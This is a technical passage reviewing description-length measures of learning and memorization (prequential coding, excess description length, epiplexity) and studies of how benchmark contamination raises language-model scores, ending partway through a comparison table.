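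Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured such codes for deep neural networks. The two-part code did very badly. A network with a million parameters takes 32 million bits at 32 bits each, about 200 times the 166,000 bits needed to transmit the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10 with no model. Published methods for shrinking networks still left the networks far too large. But a parameter file can take up many more bits than the information it holds, as the measurements of capacity showed.

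### Sending the labels instead of the model

Prequential coding transmits the labels of a dataset without transmitting the model's parameters. The sender and the receiver start with identical copies of a model and agree on every detail of training, including the random seed. Both have the inputs, but only the sender has the labels. The sender encodes the first label using the model's probabilities, and the receiver decodes it with the other copy. Both then train their copies on that label in the same way, so the copies stay identical, and they move on to the next label. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and the trained model.

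The total is the prequential code length:

L_preq = Σᵢ −log₂ Pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Pᵢ₋₁ is the model after training on the first i − 1 items. The sum is the total training loss over the first pass through the data, which training software usually records. In practice, the two sides update the model after each batch or block of items.

With this code, Blier and Ollivier transmitted the 60,000 labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in 4,100 bits instead of 199,000. The CIFAR-10 labels took 45,300 bits instead of 166,000. On new images, the networks were 99.5% and 93.3% accurate, respectively. The code is less efficient early in training, when a large network overfits the few items it has seen. After 1,000 images, one CIFAR-10 network needed fewer bits for each new label than using no model would, but its total fell to the no-model level only after 5,000 images.

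No code can compress random labels reliably, because most strings have no short description. A large network can still memorize all the labels if it trains for long enough. This doesn't lower the prequential code length, because the sender encodes each label before the network trains on it.

### Regret and excess description length

Blier and Ollivier suggested subtracting the bits that the final model needs for the same labels. They interpreted the remainder as the information that the parameters contain about the data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call this difference the prequential regret. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract what the final model would need for the same number of unseen items, which gives the excess description length:

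regret = L_preq − n × ℓ_train

excess = L_preq − n × ℓ_test

Here n is the number of training items, and ℓ_train and ℓ_test are the final model's average code lengths per item on training data and new data. The table shows the results of both formulas, in bits, for idealized runs with 1,000 yes/no labels.

| Labels | L_preq | ℓ_test | ℓ_train | Regret | Excess | Regret minus excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
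| Random, not memorized | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, memorized in later passes | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Rule, learned after 50 examples | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Same rule for 800, coin tosses for 200 | 250 | 0.2 | 0 | 250 | 50 | 200 |

Random labels take 1 bit each to encode when they first appear, and new ones still take 1 bit each at the end of training, so the excess is zero whether or not the model memorizes them. With the rule, the first 50 labels take 1 bit each and the rest almost none. In the last row, the inputs indicate which labels are random, and the model memorizes those 200 labels in later passes. Its regret of 250 bits consists of 50 for the rule and 200 for the random labels.

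This split follows from the definitions. For the same run, L_preq is the same in both formulas and cancels out:

regret − excess = (L_preq − n × ℓ_train) − (L_preq − n × ℓ_test) = n × (ℓ_test − ℓ_train)

The difference is the number of training items times the gap between test and training loss. It measures what the model learned about the training labels that did not carry over to new ones. Counterfactual memorization, averaged over a dataset, equals the same kind of gap. A single training run with held-out data can therefore give the total amount of memorization, but it can't show which items the model memorized.

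### When the model is overconfident

The difference counts stored bits only if the model's probabilities on new items are reasonable. Suppose a model memorizes 1,000 random labels and gives one answer a probability of 0.99 on every input, including new ones. On training items that answer is right and takes about 0.014 bits to encode. On new items it is wrong half the time, and each error takes 6.6 bits, so the average is 3.3 bits. The regret is then about 985 bits and the excess is about −2,330, so the difference is about 3,315 bits, more than three times the information in the labels.

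Overconfidence during the first pass instead raises the excess. If early mistakes raise the average code length of random labels to 1.2 bits, and later training brings the model back to even odds, the excess is 200 bits even though the labels contain no pattern.

Donoway and colleagues recommend stopping training before the model overfits when estimating how much it can extract from a dataset. This limits the first problem, but the estimate then describes the model at that point, not one trained for longer. Researchers could also rescale the model's probabilities on separate held-out data before measuring either loss.

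Errors in the test loss matter too, because the formula multiplies them by n. If code lengths have a standard deviation of about 1 bit across items, the average over 400 test items has a standard error of 0.05 bits. Multiplied by 1,000 training items, that error becomes 50 bits, as much as the rule contributes in the table.

### Why the excess should not be negative

Donoway and colleagues prove that the excess is at least zero on average if training is population-monotonic, which means that no update is expected to make the model worse on new data. Each item is new when the model first encodes it, so its expected code length is the model's loss on new data at that moment. The expected excess is therefore the sum, over all items, of the difference between that loss and the final model's loss on new data. If the model never gets worse on average, none of these differences can be negative.

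The assumption can fail when the learning rate is too high or when training continues until the model memorizes its training data and does worse on new items. The theorem therefore does not cover the overconfident model above. Donoway and colleagues also use it in their proof that random labels give an excess of zero, so that result has the same limitation.

The proof also shows that the excess differs from the total improvement. The excess equals n times the difference between the average loss during the first pass and the final loss. In the table, the model that learns the rule improves from 1 bit per label to zero, but its average loss over the first pass is only 0.05 bits, so its excess is 50 bits. If it had found the rule after five examples, it would have improved just as much with an excess of 5 bits. A small excess with a large improvement means the training data had to supply very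 little information.

### Simple models of learning

Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that considers m possible rules. One example picks out the right rule, which removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty. They argue that even a yes/no label can do this for a large m, because its mutual information with the rule can exceed the label's own entropy. This is a mistake because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a yes/no label gives at most 1 bit of information about the rule on average. An unexpected answer can give more, but it also takes more bits to encode. If only one of eight possible rules predicts "no", a "no" removes 3 bits of uncertainty and takes 3 bits to encode.

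A label that supplies little information can still have large effects. Suppose a model can both translate and summarize, and the task does not specify which to do. One labeled example supplies about 1 bit and improves every later answer.

Rare skills contribute little to the excess. A rule that saves 10 bits on one item in 1,000 lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits. For the same reason, the label for Feldman's rare bird would contribute little.

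In another of their examples, a task has K equally common parts, and the model learns each part from a single example. Knowing a part saves Δ bits on every item that uses it. The expected excess after n examples is then

excess = K × Δ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

With 100 parts and a saving of 5 bits, the excess is about 13 bits after 25 examples, 267 after 179 and 480 after 500. Per example, that is 0.5, 1.5 and 1.0 bits. The excess per example rises at first because each new part also makes future test items cheaper, then falls because most examples repeat parts that the model already knows. The peak comes at about 1.79 × K examples, when the model has seen about 83% of the parts. (The main text of the paper puts the transition near K ln K examples, or about 461 here, which does not match the formula.)

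The parts in this formula could be skills, but they could also be 100 unrelated facts that the model stores one at a time and is then tested on.

### Eliciting an ability or teaching a new one

Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to distinguish elicitation, which makes an existing ability usable, from teaching, which adds a new one. In elicitation, the first few examples supply nearly all the information, so the excess per example should fall as the dataset grows. In teaching, this excess should rise at first, as it does in the example with 100 parts.

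They report both patterns in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and other models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. Teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and reduced the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100. When they shuffled the labels, the excess fell to nearly zero. *Bits That Count* (2026) also finds that when a model already has an ability, a few bits, often from a single example, can unlock much of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) recovered up to half of the missing performance by training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters.

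The multiplication experiment is the best evidence that the patterns depend on what the model could already do, because the researchers changed its prior training. The patterns are weaker evidence about what kind of thing the model learned, since the excess per example could rise whether the model stored facts or acquired a skill. Learning the answer format can also distort the curve, because a model quickly learns to write "The answer is" before it gets better at finding the answer. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

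### Regret as a predictor of generalization

Yang and colleagues tested regret on image classifiers. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, varying settings such as network depth and regularization. They divided the training images into 40 blocks of increasing size and encoded each block with a network trained on the blocks before it.

On CIFAR-10, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training performance, in both loss and classification error. The best earlier measure in the comparison reached 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for error. Regret's correlations on CIFAR-100 were also above 0.9.

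Part of this agreement follows from the definitions. Dividing the earlier equation by n gives

regret / n = excess / n + (ℓ_test − ℓ_train)

Regret therefore already contains the gap in loss. When the final training loss is close to zero, regret is roughly the total loss on blocks the network had not yet trained on, and the gap is roughly the final test loss. The correlation then mostly means that networks which predicted new images badly during training still did so at the end. The correlation is still useful because measuring regret requires no separate test set. But high regret alone does not indicate memorization. A rule that takes 5,000 yes/no examples to learn gives a regret of about 5,000 bits, even if it then works perfectly on new data.

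Yang and colleagues also prove that the expected regret is at least as large as the mutual information between the training labels and the trained parameters, given the inputs. The theorem requires the final model to give the training labels at least as high a probability as an observer who knows how training works could infer from the parameters. This condition fails when the model underfits, and it can fail under strong memorization, where the observer can recover the labels almost completely from the parameters.

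The failure matters little in the second case. Encoding the labels takes at least their entropy in bits on average, and the parameters cannot contain more information about the labels than that entropy. The expected regret can therefore fall short of the mutual information by at most the number of bits the final model needs to encode the training labels, which is small if it has memorized them. If the model underfits, the shortfall can be large. Three of the CIFAR-100 networks had negative regret, and all three had a training accuracy below 25%. Yang and colleagues did not test language models.

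### Epiplexity and the value of computation

Regret and excess description length both describe a particular training run. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, instead ask how much structure a dataset contains for a learner with limited computing time. They use a two-part code but allow only programs that finish within a time limit T:

P* = the program P that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

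X is the whole dataset, |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using that program. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity. The remaining bits are the data's time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to a learner with that much time. Random characters have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a simple repeating pattern has little of either.

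Since no one can search through all programs, Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate epiplexity as the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. They measure this area, the prequential regret, for the model size and amount of training that give the shortest total code within the computing budget. When the model sees each item only once and does not overfit, training and test loss are nearly equal, so the area is also close to the excess description length.

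Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is not rigorous. Like the estimate of unintended memorization, it subtracts one upper estimate from another. There may also be no program of the estimated length that runs within the time limit. Their more careful method trains a second model on samples from the first and counts the bits needed to specify those samples to someone who already has the second model. The area estimate is typically several times larger than this count, but the two methods usually rank datasets similarly. The area estimate is therefore more reliable for comparing datasets than for measuring an absolute number of bits.

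Finzi and colleagues also use epiplexity to explain how computation can add information, although two theorems seem to rule this out. Applying a fixed function f to data cannot raise their entropy, and it can raise their Kolmogorov complexity by no more than about the length of the program for f. Yet AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, started with little more than the rules and ended up with megabytes of useful information in its parameters. Both theorems, they argue, assume unlimited computing time. The rules of chess determine the best moves for someone who can calculate every possible game, but anyone else gains information when a computer works out those moves.

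They prove one version of this for pseudorandom generators, which expand a short random seed into a long string. The string's entropy is no greater than the seed's. But if the generator is secure, no learner with a realistic amount of time can predict the string, so the string's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length. The generator's computation has added apparent randomness but no structure to learn.

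An experiment with cellular automata shows that computation can also add structure. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues updated rows of 64 cells 48 times, then trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models quickly learned to predict the result of one rule and made no progress on another. With a third, called rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the models kept learning, which gave a high epiplexity. The programs for the three rules were almost the same length and required the same amount of computation.

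The result depends on how much computing time the learner has. With a larger budget, a model that computed the updates of rule 54 step by step suddenly did better than one that predicted the final row directly. The estimated epiplexity then dropped, probably because the model had learned the short rule and no longer relied on many partial patterns.

Higher epiplexity sometimes accompanies better transfer. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with either the moves or the final position written first. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict and raised the epiplexity. After further training, the position-first models were better than the moves-first models at judging which side was ahead, but about equally good at chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, and that this structure may not help with a given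 task.

### The repeated-passage problem

Memorizing saved nothing in the first example because each label occurred only once. Repetition changes this. Suppose a licence text takes 500 bits to encode for a model that knows English but has not stored the text. A model that has stored it needs 500 extra bits in its description, plus perhaps 10 bits at each occurrence to indicate that the licence comes next. For r copies, the totals are

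without storing: 500 × r bits

with storing: 500 + 10 × r bits

Storing the licence once in the model takes fewer bits than encoding every copy in full, even with only two copies (520 bits against 1,000). With 100 copies, the totals are 1,500 and 50,000 bits. The best two-part code therefore includes the licence in the model, and epiplexity counts its 500 bits as structure, just as it would count 500 bits of grammar. Finzi and colleagues note that a model can store repeating patterns instead of encoding them again each time.

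The area under the loss curve can also overstate the amount, because a real network needs several exposures to store a passage. If the code length of the licence falls in equal steps from 500 bits at the first copy to zero at the eleventh, the first ten copies add 2,750 bits to the area, more than five times the information in the licence.

Randomly dividing the data into training and test sets does not solve the problem. If the licence is equally common in both, the stored copy reduces the number of bits needed to encode the test documents, and the excess description length includes that reduction. This is correct as a prediction about new documents, since many of them will contain the licence, but the model succeeds on that part only because it has seen the same words before. Removing repeated passages from both sets would help, as long as the search also finds near-copies.

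In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks start to use arbitrary patterns when doing so shortens the total code. The networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. Each image also had a colour that often matched the answer, and a watermark from a set of random patterns. The watermarks predicted the answer well, but only for a network that had memorized them. Under the two-part code, if memorizing the set takes 3,000 extra bits and saves 0.1 bits per image, it shortens the total code once there are more than 30,000 images.

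Marty and colleagues found that their networks used different features as the amount of data grew, in the order predicted from the code lengths. More data can therefore make a network use the shape of the digit instead of a simple shortcut, but still more can make it rely on memorized watermarks. Those watermarks shorten the code for the original data, but relying on them would fail on images from a source with different watermarks.

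### When the test set contains the training items

Excess description length depends on the test items being new. Suppose a model memorizes the 1,000 random labels in the table, and the test set consists of copies of the training items. The test loss is then zero, and the excess rises from zero to 1,000 bits. If only half the test items are copies and the model gives even odds on the others, the excess is 500 bits. The gap between test and training loss shrinks by the same amount, so memorized labels look like learning that carried over.

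The non-negativity theorem assumes an independent test set, and Donoway and colleagues state that a high excess can result from memorization as well as from understanding. Rewording the copied questions might not solve the problem, because a model may still recognize a memorized question when it is worded differently.

Contamination before the run can cause the opposite error. Suppose a model memorized a benchmark's answers during its original training, and researchers then fine-tune it on half of the questions and test it on the other half. Once the model has learned the required format, every label takes few bits to encode, even when it first appears in fine-tuning. The excess is small and the improvement large, the pattern that Donoway and colleagues associate with eliciting an existing ability, but here fine-tuning would have elicited stored answers. Newly written questions of the same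 kind would expose the difference, because the stored answers would not reduce the number of bits needed to encode their labels.

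## How much exposure to a benchmark raises its score

The exposure effect is the change in a benchmark score caused by training on benchmark material. It can be small even when contamination is extensive. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined the data for the final training stage of Olmo 3 Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. If the whole rise came from the copied puzzles, exposure raised accuracy on them by about 9 points, but some of the rise may have come from better reasoning.

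Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, distinguish memorization, which is storing test examples, from exploitation, which is using them to score higher. A model may store a question without its answer, or store an answer that it could have worked out anyway. Measuring the exposure effect therefore takes two training runs:

exposure effect = score after training with the benchmark material − score after the same training without it

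Counterfactual memorization uses the same subtraction for a single text. Here it applies to a benchmark score, and usually to many questions at once. Suppose a share p of the questions is in the training data. Exposure raises accuracy on those questions by e points, and it may also raise accuracy on the remaining questions by s points. The effect on the whole score is then

p × e + (1 − p) × s

If half of a benchmark's questions were exposed (p = 0.5), and exposure raises accuracy by 20 points on those questions (e) and 5 points on the rest (s), the overall score rises by 12.5 points. A researcher who only compared the exposed questions with the others in the same model would find a difference of 15 points and miss the 5 points that both groups gained.

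The starting model also affects the result. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), the researchers further trained a model on data that included reading-comprehension questions, some of which it might already have seen. Comparing two models trained this way therefore measures only the effect of the additional exposure. The paper also distinguishes the share of a benchmark included in the training data from the share of exposed questions in an auditor's test sample. An auditor can change the share in the sample by choosing different questions, but measuring the effect of adding more of the benchmark to the training data requires new training runs.

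### Repetition, model size and later training

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models on web text mixed with questions and correct answers from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They inserted some questions 4 times and others 12, 36 or 144 times, at random points in training, and left out 10,000 questions. The table gives accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio often called compute-optimal.

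| Parameters | Not inserted | 4 times | 12 times | 36 times | 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Four insertions raised accuracy by 6 points in the smallest model and by nearly 16 in the two largest. At 144 insertions, the gain instead shrinks with model size, from 54 points in the smallest model to 43 in the largest. All four models then answer about 96% of these questions correctly, but the larger ones could already answer more of them without exposure, so they had less room to improve. A model that would score 95% without exposure can gain at most 5 points from it.

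Bordt and colleagues also tried inserting questions only once. Accuracy often rose by one or two points, too little for their experiment to distinguish from chance.

More training on other data reduces the effect. When Bordt and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter model on 15 times the compute-optimal amount of text, they could no longer detect any benefit from inserting questions 12 times. In another run, they inserted all the questions between one and two times the compute-optimal amount, then continued with clean text. After five more compute-optimal amounts of clean text, even the questions inserted 144 times gave no measurable gain in accuracy. They also took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B and trained it on benchmark questions four times each, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing the normal training for 13% of its remaining length removed 87% of this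 gain, leaving about 2 points.

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the contamination experiment when they retrained OLMo-2-1B, which received seven times the compute-optimal amount of text. Four insertions raised accuracy by about 1 point and 144 raised it by 19, compared with about 16 and 43 points for the 1.6-billion-parameter model in the table. The two experiments used different training text and question formats, but the much smaller effects in OLMo-2-1B fit the earlier evidence of forgetting. The effect again grew with model size, across models with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

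Bordt and Pawelczyk also inserted a separate group of questions early in the run. At the end of training, they could still detect an effect for questions inserted 4 or 144 times, but not for those in between. Four copies of a question are unlikely to have a more lasting effect than 36, and the researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed systematically. The 1-point effect of four insertions may also be due to chance, because with 8,000 exposed questions, 10,000 unexposed ones and an accuracy near 55%, the standard error of the difference is about 0.75 points. Testing the same questions in models trained with and without them would rule out differences between the groups as an explanation.

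Models have less time to forget material that appears late in training. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately added complete test sets near the end of training its English-French models, which substantially changed their final scores. The paper considers such intensive leakage unlikely in ordinary training data. But benchmark text can also enter training data through its original sources. Many HellaSwag passages, for example, come from the how-to website WikiHow, so a model trained on WikiHow may have seen the correct endings.

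### When the model has to write out the solution

In a multiple-choice test, exposure only has to make the correct option more probable than the others, but a model that must write out its answer can go wrong at any token. Schaeffer and colleagues studied written answers using the MATH benchmark. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on educational web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set, with one model for each combination of size and number of copies. The copies replaced web text, so the total amount of training stayed the same.

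The models solved almost no problems with up to 10 copies, but scores jumped to near their maximum at around 100 copies. Schaeffer and colleagues had first found and fixed a fault in widely used scoring software. The software had accepted only about 70% of the benchmark's own reference solutions, so even a model that recited every solution perfectly would have scored about 70%.

At 1.4 million tokens per copy, a hundred copies make up about 21% of the smallest model's training data and 2% of the largest model's, but they would make up only about 0.001% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. The threshold does not simply scale with this share. When Magar and Schwartz increased the benchmark examples and the other text together, keeping their ratio fixed, the model memorized more. Neither the number of copies nor their share of the data is therefore enough to predict the effect in a much larger training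 run.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the models on two sets of altered problems, one with the wording changed and the other with the numbers changed. No model solved more than 0.04% of either set (two problems in 5,000), however many copies were in its training data. The high scores therefore came from reproducing stored solutions. But the models trained without any copies also scored about zero, so these tests would not have detected a small improvement in mathematical ability.

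### One copy against infinite compute

Schaeffer and colleagues claim that a single copy of the test set can be worth more than an infinite amount of computation on clean data. This claim concerns the loss on the test set, not the number of problems solved. For each number of copies R, they fitted a curve that relates the loss to the computation C used in training:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

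As C grows, the last term shrinks toward zero and the loss approaches E(R), which they call the irreducible error. Their estimate of E falls from 3.594 nats per token (about 5.2 bits) without any copies to 0.0347 nats (0.05 bits) with 316 copies. Almost all the models trained on even one copy had a loss below 3.594, so if training without copies can never get below that value, no amount of it can match them.

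Schaeffer and colleagues measured the losses of the contaminated models, but they extrapolated the limit for clean training from a curve with three adjustable parameters, fitted to five model sizes whose training computation spans a factor of about 100. At a limit of 3.594 nats, even an infinitely large model would typically give the correct next token a probability of only 2.7%. That is hard to believe for mathematical solutions, in which each line often follows from the one before. The clean models in the fit could solve almost none of the problems. If larger models learn algebra, their loss can fall well below the extrapolated limit. Schaeffer and colleagues state that the claim assumes the curve holds indefinitely.

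Training on a single copy of the test set may also lower the loss partly by teaching a model how MATH solutions are written, including their notation and layout, which would help it predict new MATH problems too. Comparing the loss on the test set with the loss on similar problems outside the training data would separate this effect from memorization of the test set. Models trained on one copy still scored near zero, so that exposure had a negligible effect on the score.

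### What later training and sampling do to stored solutions

Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models for up to 16 times as long, using fresh web text. This lowered the test loss of models trained on few or no copies of the benchmark but raised it for models trained on many. The effect changed direction at 32 copies in the 34-million-parameter model and at 1 copy in the 93-million-parameter model. The larger model also received almost three times as much fresh text at each setting, so its size may not be the only reason for the difference.

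Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set and raised it for those that had seen more. On altered problems that the models had never seen, it lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases. Fine-tuning apparently taught the models something that carried over to new problems while erasing stored solutions. A model's benchmark score can therefore fall after fine-tuning even as its general competence improves.

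The score also depends on how the model chooses its tokens. At a sampling temperature of 0, it always outputs the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens according to their probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 halved the scores of models with 10 or fewer copies, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. To recite a solution, a model must draw every token correctly. If each correct token has a probability of 0.99, the model completes a 100-token solution in 37% of attempts and a 400-token solution in 2%. In the largest model, with 316 copies, the higher temperature reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of about 400.

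A model can still recite long solutions reliably if it becomes more certain as it goes along. Schaeffer and colleagues approximate the loss at the t-th token as

L(t) = E + A × t^(−α)

If E is above zero, every further token adds at least a fixed amount of loss, so the probability of reciting the whole solution falls exponentially with its length. If E is zero and α is greater than 1, the total loss stays finite, and the probability stays above some positive value however long the solution is. Some heavily contaminated models fit this second case at low temperatures. A model that can solve the problem can also depart from the stored wording and still reach the right answer.

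### Answers that no skill can supply

A model can use both stored answers and skill on ordinary questions. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, removed skill by inventing 2,048 small programming tasks whose answers no one could work out. Each task gave a key and four possible values for one part of a program. A private list matched each key to one value, and nothing in the task indicated which. Singh ran each program with each of the four values and kept only tasks where exactly one value passed every test.

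The tasks covered database queries in SQL and data transformations in Python. For each of two models and each kind of task, Singh randomly divided the tasks into two halves and trained two adapters, which are small sets of additional parameters attached to an otherwise unchanged model. One adapter received the answers to one half, and the other received the answers to the other half. Both also received similar unrelated training. Every task could therefore serve as its own control:

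effect = average over tasks of (accuracy with the adapter that saw the answer − accuracy with the other adapter)

This avoids the problem of exposed and unexposed questions that differ in difficulty. Singh sampled 16 responses for each task and condition and obtained these accuracies:

| Model | Tasks | Without the answer in training | With it | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 |
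| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 |

Accuracy without exposure is near 25% by design, because a model that hasn't seen the answers can only pick at random among four values. Any reliable improvement must come from stored associations. If a model has stored a share k of the answers and picks the rest at random, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. The four results then correspond to storing about 4% to 14% of the answers, even though each answer appeared 64 times in the training data, 32 times in each of two formats.

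The experiment is good evidence that exposure raised scores, but not that ordinary contamination typically raises them by 3 to 11 points. Singh applied the adapters at 28% to 44% of their full strength and used a sampling temperature of 1.8 for one of the four combinations. Different settings could have given larger or smaller effects. Each result also comes from a single pair of adapters, so the uncertainty intervals do not include differences between training runs.

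The effects persisted when Singh changed the tasks. Rewording the tasks left effects of 3.21 to 10.31 points, and renaming tables, columns or data fields left effects of 2.80 to 5.60 points. The altered tasks kept the same key and the same correct value, so the stored link between them still gave the answer. The wording around the key mattered somewhat, since renaming cut two of the four effects by about half or more.

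### Duplicates that share no wording

Training data can also contain semantic duplicates, which are items worded differently from a test item but sufficient for learning to solve it. Spiesberger and colleagues give an example from MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems. One problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data for Olmo 3 contained a function that does this with different variable names and a different method.

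Spiesberger and colleagues searched for such cases in 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data (the large body of text used in the first and longest stage of training) and all of the data for its later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For every test problem, they then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to judge whether the closest matches were duplicates, and a stronger model to recheck the pairs it accepted. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks.

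Spiesberger and colleagues regard these figures as minimums, because they did not search all the data and the first judge missed some duplicates. But false alarms can greatly inflate the share of problems with at least one duplicate. If the judges wrongly accepted only 1.4% of pairs, checking 100 pairs per problem would produce at least one false duplicate for about 76% of problems. In a test on 190 hand-labelled pairs, the first judge accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates, although the recheck should have removed some of these errors. False alarms can't explain the MBPP result, since about 40% of the sampled close matches counted as duplicates. For CodeForces, a safer figure is 28.4%, the share of problems whose single closest match was a duplicate.

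Standard filters look for shared strings, so they miss most such pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters on the duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates or 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. Together, the filters removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

It is less clear that a filter should remove all of them. The definition includes any training task that has a test problem as a special case, such as flattening a list, which is a common exercise for beginners. Deleting all such tasks would also remove material that teaches a general skill, as deleting all examples of multiplication would.

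### Gains on other questions from the same benchmark

Exposure to some questions can also improve answers to others. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term shallow generalization for gains that extend to unseen questions in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. They split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. One benchmark, MuSR, consists of murder mysteries that a program generated from logical structures. Its semantic duplicates told new stories based on the same logic.

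| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Half seen in training | Other half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | New stories, same logic | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
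| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so Olmo 3 must have learned something that applies to these mysteries in general. The training examples included worked reasoning by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which may have taught Olmo 3 how to approach this kind of puzzle. Exact copies of MBPP problems raised accuracy by about 17 points on the copied half but only 2 on the other, which suggests that the model mostly stored individual solutions.

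The control benchmarks are meant to show whether a broader skill has improved. For MuSR, the control was TrueDetective, another set of detective stories. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it before fine-tuning, and guessing gives about 24%. A test this difficult could easily miss a real improvement in reasoning. For ZebraLogic, the control was ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, so better logic might not affect the score much. MBPP had the most suitable control, the programming benchmark HumanEval. Semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, so here the gain extended beyond MBPP. The evidence that gains are limited to a single benchmark is therefore weak. Bordt and Pawelczyk also found gains across benchmarks. Training a partly trained OLMo-2-1B on the answers to ARC-Easy raised its accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points.

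Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned on the non-duplicate texts most similar to each benchmark. This produced little or no gain on MuSR and MBPP and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 22.9%. They conclude that a similar topic is not enough to raise a score. But for MuSR, the search had found no murder mysteries of the same kind in the corpus, so these texts were a poor comparison. A better comparison would have used newly generated mysteries with different logic and the same style of worked reasoning. If those had raised accuracy as much as the duplicates did, the gain would not have depended on duplicates.

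To test a realistic amount of exposure, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common natural duplicates are. For a given MBPP problem, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training examples were semantic duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples. They then fine-tuned three models on either 10,000 ordinary examples or the same set with 500 examples replaced by four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 mysteries.

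Part of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because the comparison model's accuracy on these mysteries fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The increases were clearer in the two Qwen models. The duplication rate is realistic for a single problem, but duplicates of all 125 problems together made up 5% of the data, and the models trained on each duplicate ten times. The researchers also took that rate from MBPP because they found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

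### Why rewording gives such different results

When the wording changed, the gains disappeared in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment but survived in Singh's, and in that of Spiesberger and colleagues they spread to other questions. Opoku and Banahene (2026) report an intermediate result in *CleanScore*. They fine-tuned four models on the original wording of 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic. Compared with problems they had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen, so about 76% of the gain carried over (95% interval, 50% to 113%).

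| Study | Models | When exposure occurred | What the training supplied | Result on changed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 34 to 344 million parameters | Training from scratch | Complete problems and solutions | Gain disappeared |
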